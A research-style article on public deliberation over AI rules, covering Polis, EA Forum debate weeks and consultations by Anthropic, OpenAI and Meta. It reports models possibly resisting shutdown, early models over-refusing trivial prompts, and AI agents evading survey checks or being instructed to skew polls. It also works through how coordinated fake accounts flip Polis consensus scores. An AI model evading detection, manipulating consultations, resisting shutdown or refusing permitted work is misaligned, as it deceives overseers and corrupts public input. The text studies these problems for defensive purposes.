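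None of these claims rules out a ban on cruelty that aims only to protect users. But Suleyman also says people should not treat models as though they had feelings, and he might see such a ban as a step in that direction. He said in December that Microsoft would not adopt measures comparable to Anthropic's welfare protections, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026). Some people who deny AI consciousness could therefore support the ban, but Suleyman probably would not if Anthropic defended it as a way to protect Claude.

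Agreement would be harder to reach on how Anthropic trains Claude, which is Suleyman's main target. An overlapping consensus covers only the rule, but Claude's constitution also gives the model reasons, and Suleyman objects to some of them. If Anthropic removed the passages about moral status, Suleyman would largely have won the argument. Replacing them with "experts disagree" wouldn't satisfy him, because he thinks calling the matter uncertain creates a false equivalence.

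The two sides might agree on the more general principle that developers should not make AI systems seem more conscious than the evidence supports. Caviola similarly recommends designing systems that don't add to moral confusion unnecessarily. But Anthropic could argue that Claude is being honest when it expresses uncertainty, while Suleyman thinks that expressing it creates the confusion. The two sides would disagree again as soon as somebody had to apply the principle, as Waldron expects to happen with religious toleration.

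Part of the disagreement can be tested. Anthropic could train two otherwise identical versions of a model, only one of them on the passages about moral status, and let outside researchers measure which was more likely to resist shutdown. If they found no difference, Suleyman's argument about control would be weaker. If the passages made the model much harder to control, even people who take AI welfare seriously would have a reason to change them. Suleyman calls for urgent public debate and shared norms on how companies write such documents, so the two sides might at least agree to discuss the results.

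### The Effective Altruism Forum's debate weeks

The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a website for people interested in how to do the most good, held a debate week on AI welfare from 1 to 7 July 2024. Logged-in users could use a slider to show how much they agreed or disagreed with the statement "AI welfare should be an EA priority", and could move their position later if they changed their minds. According to the organiser's *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, 558 people voted and 27 authors contributed posts.

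Fifty-three voters (9.5%) moved by at least a quarter of the scale at least once. The organiser had hoped for 25. But the count doesn't show whether the voters came closer together. If 27 people had moved a quarter of the scale towards agreement and 26 had moved the same distance away, the average would hardly have changed. The count also leaves out anyone who changed their mind but didn't return to the slider.

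Only 30 people cited a post when they changed their vote, too few to rank the most persuasive posts reliably. The event's announcement came second, although the organiser hadn't meant to include it. It may have ranked so high partly because the software automatically credited a post when someone moved a slider inside it, whether or not the post had persuaded them.

Many users complained about the wording. Someone who disagreed that AI welfare should be a priority might think AI can't be conscious, think malaria is more urgent, or doubt that anyone knows how to help. The slider would put people with any of these views in the same place. The organiser concluded that the next statement should be either unambiguous and empirical or clearly about values.

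Wording caused trouble again in March 2026, when the Forum held a week on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and animals. *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* proposed the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals", and defined "probably" as 70%. A commenter pointed out that anyone who put the chance at 60% should vote no and anyone at 80% should vote yes, so the slider positions between no and yes had no meaning. They suggested a scale from 0% to 100%, but that would have required more programming, so the organiser planned to drop "probably" instead.

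The revised statement avoided the cut-off, but a vote near the middle could still mean either a moderate probability or weak conviction. The page for the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* shows the final vote, from 29 March, as an image, with no average or number of voters in the text. The vote was about the fate of animals, so it does not show what voters thought about the moral status of AI.

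The voters in both weeks were Forum users who chose to take part, so the results can't show what the public thinks. Neither week had a control group, so nobody knows how many people would have moved the slider without reading the posts. The Forum could have found out in 2024 by asking a random half of its users to vote again before they read anything.

The 2024 week did lead to some discussion elsewhere. In a comment on the retrospective, the organiser of a reading group with about six attendees recalled presenting them with an AI that might be developing sentience. Almost everyone wanted to destroy it immediately. They could not think of a way for an AI to show that it deserved moral consideration without also showing that it was dangerous. A larger deliberation could usefully take up this problem, because the same behaviour could increase support for both protection and control, though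 the group was too small to be evidence of public opinion.

### Asking better questions

Dreksler and colleagues recommend participatory research that lets people engage more deeply with the science and ethics. Their own survey took the median member of the public 18 minutes. A longer deliberation could avoid the problems with the Forum's wording by using a separate statement for each part of the dispute, such as:

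- Something without a living body could be conscious.
- A being that feels nothing could still have moral status.
- If there is a one-in-five chance that an AI system can suffer, its developer should avoid causing it apparent distress when this costs little.
- Companies should stop users from abusing chatbots, whatever the chatbots feel.

Someone who rejected the first three statements could still accept the last. If Polis's opinion groups mostly reflected views about consciousness, the convener could look for policies that both groups supported. An argument map could then record people's reasons, to show whether the agreement would hold after a new discovery about consciousness.

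The choice of statements could also influence how political camps form. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* argues that people have not yet settled into sides on this subject, and that early debates may shape the sides they eventually take. It warns against a division between people who care only about users wrongly seeing consciousness in AI and people who care only about AI that really is conscious, since both problems could be serious. It favors a debate about whether to prevent the creation of digital minds or to allow it and protect their interests.

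When choosing participants, the convener should ask candidates about their use of AI companions as well as their attitudes to AI. If Caviola is right about emotional bonds, people who use companions will have some of the strongest views.

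## Who can tilt the result?

The convener of a Polis conversation writes the seed statements, moderates and recruits, and so has more influence over the result than any participant. Outsiders can also shift the result by voting more than once or by sending in AI agents. A language model that summarises the conversation may leave views out.

### What the convener decides

In the 119 conversations that Gelauff studied, conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements before anyone else voted. In 61% of the conversations, they added more after voting began.

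Seed statements affect which disagreement the opinion groups reflect. Suppose participants are evenly split on two unrelated questions, whether chatbots can suffer and whether governments should regulate AI companies. If the convener writes ten statements on suffering and three on regulation, people who disagree only about suffering will vote differently on ten statements, while people who disagree only about regulation will vote differently on three. The main axis of the map will then separate people by their views on suffering. If the numbers were reversed, the same people would appear to be divided over regulation, and a convener could make either choice in good faith.

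Wording can also tilt the result. "Companies should protect chatbots from abuse" and "Companies should police how people talk to chatbots" could describe the same rule, but they would probably get different votes. In Gelauff's data, 29.4% of votes on opening seed statements were disagreements, compared with 17.0% on participants' own statements. Conveners may write divisive seed statements on purpose, since they learn little from a statement that everyone accepts.

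About half of the conversations (59 of 119) used strict moderation, in which nobody sees a participant's statement until the convener approves it. In Gelauff's wider collection, the share was 37%. Conveners rejected about 45% of all submitted statements, and Polis didn't notify the people who wrote them. A few large conversations account for many of the rejections. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where participants could vote on nearly everything available, and 30% in more open-ended ones.

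*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* also reports that keeping only the statements marked for inclusion removes about half of each Polis dataset it uses, though some of the removed statements had received no votes.

Many submissions are duplicates or off topic, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove censorship. Gelauff examined 1,212 rejected statements that had received at least ten votes before conveners removed them. Compared with other statements in the same conversations, they drew more passes but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that conveners mostly removed confusing or irrelevant statements rather than unpopular ones. But the comparison can't include statements rejected before anyone voted, where a biased convener could do the most damage.

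A convener can also keep many voters from seeing a statement by being slow to approve it. Only about 8.5% of participants are known to have returned for a second session, so most people who voted on the first day would never see a statement approved on the third.

Recruitment can reverse a result without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 20% of people who doubt that chatbots can suffer want a pause in chatbot development, as do 80% of people who think chatbots might suffer. If doubters make up 70% of the public, public support for a pause is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 38%. If the convener advertises mainly in an AI welfare newsletter and doubters make up 30% of participants, support among participants is 62%.

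Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the groups' approval rates, would be about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in both cases. The score therefore gives some protection against one camp turning up in larger numbers, but much less against a change in who belongs to each group.

### One person, many participants

By default, Polis recognises participants by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser. Someone who deletes the cookie, opens a private window or switches devices can take part again as a new participant. Gelauff notes that the platform puts easy access ahead of reliable identification, although conveners can require people to log in.

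The median participant spent about four minutes on a first visit. At that pace, one person could pose as 20 participants in 80 minutes. The median conversation had 332 participants, so 20 more would be a noticeable addition of about 6%.

The effect of coordinated accounts depends on which opinion group they join. In the earlier example with groups of 50 and 20 people, 45 members of the larger group and 4 of the smaller one agreed that no chatbot can suffer. Suppose 20 coordinated accounts copy the smaller group's votes on most statements, so Polis places them in that group. They then agree that no chatbot can suffer and disagree that developers should publish their tests.

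| Statement | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot can suffer | 46/52 × 5/22 ≈ 0.20 | 46/52 × 25/42 ≈ 0.53 |
| Developers should publish their tests | 36/52 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 | 36/52 × 15/42 ≈ 0.25 |

The accounts have reversed the ranking without any real participant changing a vote. The statement about suffering now looks like common ground, even though 16 of the 20 real people in the smaller group didn't agree with it.

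Blocking a consensus can take even fewer accounts. Suppose two groups of 100 people each support a statement by 80 votes to 20, which gives a score of (81/102)² ≈ 0.63. Fifteen more accounts then vote so alike, and so differently from everyone else, that Polis treats them as a third group. If they all reject the statement, Polis multiplies the score by 1/17 and it falls to 0.04, although 74% of participants still agree. If Polis had put them in one of the existing groups, the score would have been about 0.55.

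The accounts would also influence which statement ranks first, because a statement they all supported would lose only about 6% of its score. This is a side effect of how Polis protects minorities. The formula treats a small group with a serious objection the same as one that wants to sabotage the result.

### Do coordinated accounts give themselves away?

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues that mobilising people on Polis brings no advantage. If a thousand people vote exactly the same way, they appear as a single dot on the map, and the area that represents the variety of opinion doesn't grow. Elsewhere, Tang calls the method "essentially clone proof" because it doesn't count heads.

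This is true of the area on the map but not of the calculations behind it. Polis calculates its averages and axes from every participant's votes. If a thousand identical accounts joined 200 real people, they would supply 83% of the rows in the table of votes and could change which disagreement the map displays. The consensus score also counts individual accounts within each group, which is why the 20 accounts in the example could raise it.

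Tang's defence works best against accounts that form their own group and try to create a false consensus. They can't do this alone, because the score also depends on approval in the other groups. But they can block a consensus, and accounts that imitate an existing group won't show up as a separate dot.

*Gaming Polis*, from the nonprofit Computational Democracy Project, says that many forms of manipulation would be "trivial to detect" in the data, but gives no details, to avoid helping attackers. It also says that a large turnout from one camp isn't gaming the system, and is valuable because organisers may know less about that camp's views than they think. That is reasonable if the organisers want to learn what the camp believes, but the conversation's overall percentages would no longer describe the public.

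Argument-based tools are also vulnerable to organised groups. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which concerns software that selects arguments for deliberative polls, tests attacks by coalitions of up to 25% of participants. In one attack, members link their own arguments to the most popular argument on their side to benefit from its support. In another, they endorse each other's posts. The tests assume that nobody has more than one account, so a platform using this method would need a separate way to keep out fake accounts.

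### Documented cases

The clearest public examples come from other systems. After a Democratic presidential debate in June 2019, users of pro-Trump communities on 4chan and Reddit urged each other to vote in online polls for low-polling candidates, as Collins and Popken (2019) reported for NBC News. They were real people rather than bots, so a check for duplicate accounts might not have stopped them.

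Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, is a closer parallel to Polis. A note normally appears only if people who have often disagreed rate it as helpful. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect. Notes disappeared at a higher rate than usual from 84 posts by the prime minister and other Conservative accounts. The campaign didn't always succeed, and Indicator could not establish who ran it.

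Simulations suggest that this weakness is general. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. A filter removed most dishonest raters when they were rare. But once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus that the filter used to identify them, and the system published no helpful notes.

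Even when raters were honest, over 40% of helpful notes went unpublished in every realistic condition. The 12% figure doesn't apply to Polis, which uses a different formula, but both systems let a small group withhold cross-group approval.

Gelauff excluded two of 271 Polis conversations because of concerns about vote integrity. That rate is low, but it leaves out any manipulation that nobody noticed, and outsiders probably had little reason to interfere in most of these conversations.

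### Can AI agents pass as participants?

Most research on this question concerns paid online surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that kept the same age, income and education throughout, remembered its earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. When asked to type 17 if human or the first five digits of pi if a language model, it always typed 17. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct the agent to skew a poll's results.

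Better tests catch most agents. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests that only 2.4% of people failed when they took the survey in person. On seven online platforms, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one. Some of these respondents were probably people who pasted in text, so the figures don't give the exact share of AI agents. The tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know the tests. One designer who did know them built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 a run.

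Other researchers think the alarm is premature. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* distinguishes what agents can do from how often people use them. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study found signs of AI in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection software, which Westwood says outsiders can't check. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, also argue that warnings about AI contamination are overstated. Zhang and colleagues found the lowest failure rate on Prolific and the highest on Mechanical Turk, which agrees with the Prolific-funded study on which platforms are riskier.

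These findings are less reassuring for a public consultation than for a paid survey. An agent that costs $6.23 to earn a $1 fee loses money, but a company that wanted to influence AI regulation could run it 20 times for about $125. Agents are also getting cheaper. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine set-ups, three of which ran on the researchers' own computer with no usage fees. These passed most checks, and no single check reliably caught every agent.

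Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people in that study, while Zhang and colleagues found that typing patterns were the most effective test. But people can take part in Polis just by clicking agree, disagree or pass, so a Polis conversation may lack both signals.

The browser agents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often identified themselves as AI and refused to complete surveys that weren't meant for them. Such behaviour would stop some careless users, but Westwood's results show that simple instructions can override it.

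An attacker could also coordinate many agents. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) warns that groups of AI personas could create a false consensus that seems to bridge political divides. On Polis, personas could imitate members of two opinion groups so that a statement gained support in both. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) considers campaigns that combine people and AI more likely than fully automated ones, because effective operations still need local networks. A few people who know how each group talks and votes could direct the agents.

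### What AI summaries leave out

Even if every vote is genuine, few officials will read thousands of statements, so the summary may have more influence than the data. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) had Claude summarise a conversation in Kentucky. Claude wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". Those comments included calls to treat addiction as a health issue and calls for harsher sentences, so a reader couldn't tell what the group wanted.

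*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures omissions more systematically. For each of two questions, 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Eighteen language models summarised the opinions. Another model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the researchers identified minority opinions | Gap on tariffs | Gap on how AI changes life |
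|---|---|---|
| People said their view was unusual | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Software found the content unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap is how much worse the summaries represented minority opinions than the rest. When the researchers split opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap for minority opinions. However, the scoring model's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, so its score for any single opinion is rough.

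A small average gap can hide a serious omission. A gap of 0.08 could mean that a summary represents every minority opinion slightly worse than other opinions, or that it represents nine out of ten just as well and almost entirely leaves out the tenth. In tests of 2025 models on ten questions, summaries also stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions to work from. Newer models may do better, but a convener who collects 10,000 comments still can't assume that the summary uses them all.

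Weinberg adds that summaries of multilingual consultations often adopt the framing of speakers of the majority language. This could matter for a global conversation about AI, where English speakers might write most of the comments.

### Simulated participants

A convener could skip recruitment and ask a language model to predict what people would say. In a Kentucky trial, Small, Vendrov and colleagues gave a model each participant's earlier votes and asked it to predict their next vote. Its probabilities were nearly accurate, meaning that people agreed about 80% of the time when it put the chance of agreement at 80%. But the researchers said that replacing participants with such predictions would be "catastrophic" for large-scale deliberation.

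Later results also give reason for caution. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models trained for the task correctly predicted which of two policies a person preferred about 70–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, simulated lawmakers produced statements with a wider range of views than their parties' official communications, but mostly for parties on the left and in the centre.

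A model that is right 75% of the time can get the overall result badly wrong. If 60% of people support a policy and the errors are equally likely on each side, the model's estimate of support will be 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55%. If all the errors favour one side, the estimate will be either 35% or 85%, depending on the side.

Describing a person's background to the model may not fix this. *Simulating Public Opinion* reviews evidence that models' answers differ substantially from those of American demographic groups, and that asking a model to answer as a member of a group usually helps only modestly. Adding information about people's attitudes and moral views can improve predictions, but a convener has to survey real people to get that information.

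Simulating participants is especially awkward in disputes about AI, because a developer could use its own model to predict what the public wants the developer to do, and nobody would have a chance to object or raise a new concern. Simulated participants are safer for testing a deliberation before real people take part, for instance to find confusing seed statements.

### What safeguards cost

Random selection is the strongest protection against outsiders because people can't invite themselves. Tang describes selecting 447 people through a stratified sample, which matches the population on chosen characteristics. Tang says Engaged California, a state consultation programme, used the same approach. But people who care about the issue can't join unless they are selected, and a sample of 447 would contain only four or five people with a view that 1% of the public holds. Random selection also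 doesn't constrain the convener, who still writes the seeds and moderates the statements.

Identity checks let more people take part while making duplicate accounts harder to create. Requiring a phone number is a weak check because one person can own several SIM cards, though Tang thinks this is solvable if the duplicate accounts vote identically in quick succession. Checking official documents is stronger but may drive away people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as employees who want to criticise an AI company.

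A verified person can also let AI answer for them, so verifying identity doesn't establish who wrote an answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though this doesn't prove they used AI.

Published data let outsiders look for accounts that vote alike or arrive in bursts. Polis exports include the time of each vote and the statements that conveners rejected, so critics can also check for biased moderation. But the exports don't record when the convener approved or rejected a statement, or what each participant saw. A log of both would help, and so would telling authors why the convener rejected their statements. Publishing the exact tests for fake accounts is riskier. Zhang and colleagues found that knowing the tests was critical to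 evading them, and recommend changing them regularly.

Rerunning the clustering, as Gelauff advises, can show whether a result depends on a few accounts or statements. An analyst could remove suspicious accounts or the seed statements and check whether the same groups and top statements remain. This requires statistical skill, and a convener could also tilt the result by running ten versions and publishing the most convenient one. Announcing the method before voting starts would reduce that risk.

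In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), Beth Simone Noveck recommends that readers of AI summaries be able to trace each claim to what people said, and that participants be able to contest it. Links to the original statements make invented claims easier to catch, but they don't show what the summary leaves out. Small, Vendrov and colleagues suggest having a model score how well the summary represents each comment, so that a human editor can read the comments it represents worst. They also propose asking participants to correct the summary, which takes time and works only if people come back.

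Weinberg wants independent tests of whether AI tools preserve rare and dissenting views as well as human summarisers do, and would keep tools that fail out of public deliberations. No established international standard for such tests exists yet, so a government that buys a summarising tool has to design its own tests or trust the vendor.

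## Have AI developers acted on what the public said?

AI developers have made a few small changes after consulting the public, but they have kept the final decision. The clearest example is a principle about disability that Anthropic added to Claude's training rules in 2024. It came from an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose rules for a chatbot.

### How Anthropic turned votes into training rules

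In 2023, Anthropic trained Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, or constitution. An AI model compares two possible responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic then uses many such choices to train Claude. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, saw a way for the public to take part, because anyone can read a written principle or propose another one.

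*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and CIP tried to act on public input. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused statements. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, so the screening excluded a large part of the public.

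The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

CIP moderated the conversation alone, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275 statements. It removed a much larger share than the 45% that conveners rejected in Gelauff's collection, though many of the removed statements were duplicates or nonsense. CIP also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to report anything. Today's AI agents can send emails, so the same statement would now raise a practical question.

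The researchers ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the approval rates of the opinion groups. They then worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. There were two groups, so a statement needed about 85% approval in each (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72), or higher approval in one to offset lower approval in the other.

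The researchers matched the number of ideas in the two constitutions to make them comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail. If Anthropic's list had contained 60 ideas, fewer of the public's ideas would have been included.

The cut-off also removed some of the most important disagreements. One statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution takes no position on the matter. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles.

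Three researchers then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Because of the merging, an idea from dozens of people could count no more than an idea from one person. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the experiment, acknowledges that keeping duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that the team wasn't sure it had made the right choice.

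About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it described what the AI should do more often than what it should avoid.

### Did the public's rules change the model?

The researchers trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
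|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, in Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, in Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Stereotype bias (BBQ) | lower in all nine categories | higher in all nine |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher |

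The public's rules didn't make the model less capable. In Elo scoring, which is based on which of two models' responses people prefer, a 22-point lead means being preferred in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference in harmlessness only just statistically significant. It's also unclear which model was less harmful, because they call the measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the table.

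The bias test uses questions that don't contain enough information to answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. The public model's advantage was largest for disability and physical appearance. The public constitution's emphasis on accessibility could explain the result for disability. But Anthropic describes the overall difference as small. The researchers also trained only one model per constitution, so the experiment can't show how much bias scores would vary if they repeated the training.

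The models trained on the two constitutions did not differ noticeably in political leaning, and both gave answers somewhat closer to those of liberals. The public model's answers were less similar to those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

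These tests don't directly measure whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

Training also involved choices that the participants knew nothing about. The researchers used the same prompts to train both models. Anthropic later called this a likely mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" with an apology for being harmful, so the researchers gave the harmlessness data less weight. They doubted they could have trained the models without close help from the method's developers. An independent body would therefore probably need Anthropic's help to turn a public vote into a working model.

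### What reached Claude

Anthropic never released the model trained on the public constitution. But Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, released in March 2024. The principle is that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were the same as in 2023.

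This counts as acting on public input, because Anthropic changed a product and named the public consultation as the source. But the change was small, given that the public constitution contained 95 ideas and about half its concepts were missing from Anthropic's own constitution.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. In *Claude’s new constitution*, Anthropic says it asked external experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, but mentions no public consultation. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks colleagues and external reviewers, and credits several Claude models as co-authors.

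The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic showed that public input works, then ignored the experiment when it published its 79-page constitution. Abiri also says that 50% overlap between the two earlier constitutions means 50% divergence.

The divergence figure may overstate the conflict between the two documents, because a principle that appears in only one doesn't necessarily contradict the other. Abiri's claim that the 2026 constitution incorporates none of the experiment's lessons may also be too strong. Under the constitution, Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, which resembles the public's emphasis on impartiality. But Anthropic could have arrived at that idea without the experiment, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the experiment influenced the constitution.

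The new format may also make public input harder to use. A Polis statement fits easily into a list of one-line principles, but not into a long document about how to weigh reasons. A consultation on the 2026 constitution would probably need to collect people's reasons as well as their votes.

Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says the company hopes these discussions might inform the constitution. One session led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude misbehaved less in several internal tests. But the idea came from people Anthropic chose to consult, so it doesn't show what the wider public wants.

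### OpenAI's changes to the Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten outside teams $100,000 each, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, to develop and test ways for the public to help decide what rules AI should follow. OpenAI said the experiments weren't intended to bind its decisions. In early 2024, it announced a team to build on them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to change the company's rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. Around a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

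OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model ranked the same responses according to its interpretation of the Spec, which participants didn't read. Its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate support for the Spec because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the language model had already learned from data about human preferences, and its rankings might match people's even where the Spec is vague.

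The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted new rules and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a language model checked against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people wanted models to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

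After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or because they weren't practical. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company changed its guidance on political content for a broad audience but declined to act on two other preferences, one of them about political content tailored to particular people.

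OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution about tailored political content. A participant who sees one persuasive message can judge whether it is a good answer, but can't see what might happen if someone used the model to send personalised versions to millions of voters. This is also a reason to explain the wider risk to participants and ask them again. OpenAI didn't show them its final proposals, so they had no chance to say whether it had understood their views.

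The company published the participants' data, so outsiders can look for preferences it overlooked. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has used deliberative polls, which give participants more time and information than a Polis vote. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They met by video in groups of about ten, and each country had its own control group.

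The agenda covered ten questions, including whether chatbots should remember past conversations, whether they should seem human, and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. Participants became more positive about AI, and the attitudes of AI users and non-users moved closer together. Stanford's announcement doesn't mention any change to Meta's chatbots.

In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) says Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too. The news site Democracy Technologies quotes someone, apparently speaking for Meta, who calls the commitment to democratic input "very real" but says the company still has to work out how best to bring such input into its system.

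Meta held another forum in October 2024, this time on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users. According to Meta's *Community Forums*, 887 people took part in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They discussed how far agents should personalise their behaviour and act without being asked.

In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta and Stanford for a forum with 503 people in the United States and India. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky uses if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural preferences instead of guessing them from a person's location or language.

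These findings are specific enough for a company to act on, for example by requiring an agent to get approval before making a payment. But neither Meta's account nor Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* identifies a product that changed because of the forum. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Cohere changed anything. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

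The main exercises compare as follows:

| Exercise | Question | Participants | Method | Who set the question | Change traced | Company bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and CIP, 2023 | What rules should a chatbot follow? | 1,002 in the US | Polis | Anthropic and CIP | One principle in Claude 3 | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Which responses are best? | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Rankings and written reasons | OpenAI | Guidance on political content | No |
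| Meta, 2023 | How should chatbots treat users? | 1,545 in four countries | Deliberative poll | Meta and partners | None identified | No |
| Meta, 2024 | How should agents interact with users? | 887 in five countries | Deliberative poll | Meta and partners | None identified | No |
| Six companies, 2025 | How should people use agents? | 503 in the US and India | Deliberative poll | Companies and Stanford | None identified | No |

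The two exercises that led to identifiable changes both compared public views with an existing document. This may have made the results easier to act on, since the researchers could point to a missing principle or a sentence to rewrite. It also makes changes easier to see. Meta could have changed a design after a forum without outsiders knowing.

### Participation without power

Supporters of these exercises point out that someone has to choose how a chatbot behaves, and that it is now usually a small group of employees. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that companies competing for profit may overlook how ordinary people see the ethical problems. Consulting even 1,000 people can reveal something the employees missed, as the disability principle shows.

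Huang and colleagues also cite an argument from fairness by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks developers should look for principles that people widely accept as fair, instead of trying to program the one true moral theory into AI. People who dislike a particular rule may still accept it if the process for choosing it was fair. In the Polis experiment, every participant had an equal opportunity to vote, but only the researchers decided what to remove, where to put the cut-off and how to word the final principles.

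*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. Polis's score partly addresses this by protecting the smaller opinion group, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 150 of the 1,002 participants had rejected a principle and made up 15% of each group, the principle could still have reached the cut-off.

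Abiri mainly objects to who has authority, regardless of how good the method is. Publishing a constitution shows people what a company intends, but doesn't make the company accountable to them. Abiri adds that the 2026 constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and that models for the US military may have different rules. Even a constitution written entirely by the public would therefore not influence some of the most consequential uses.

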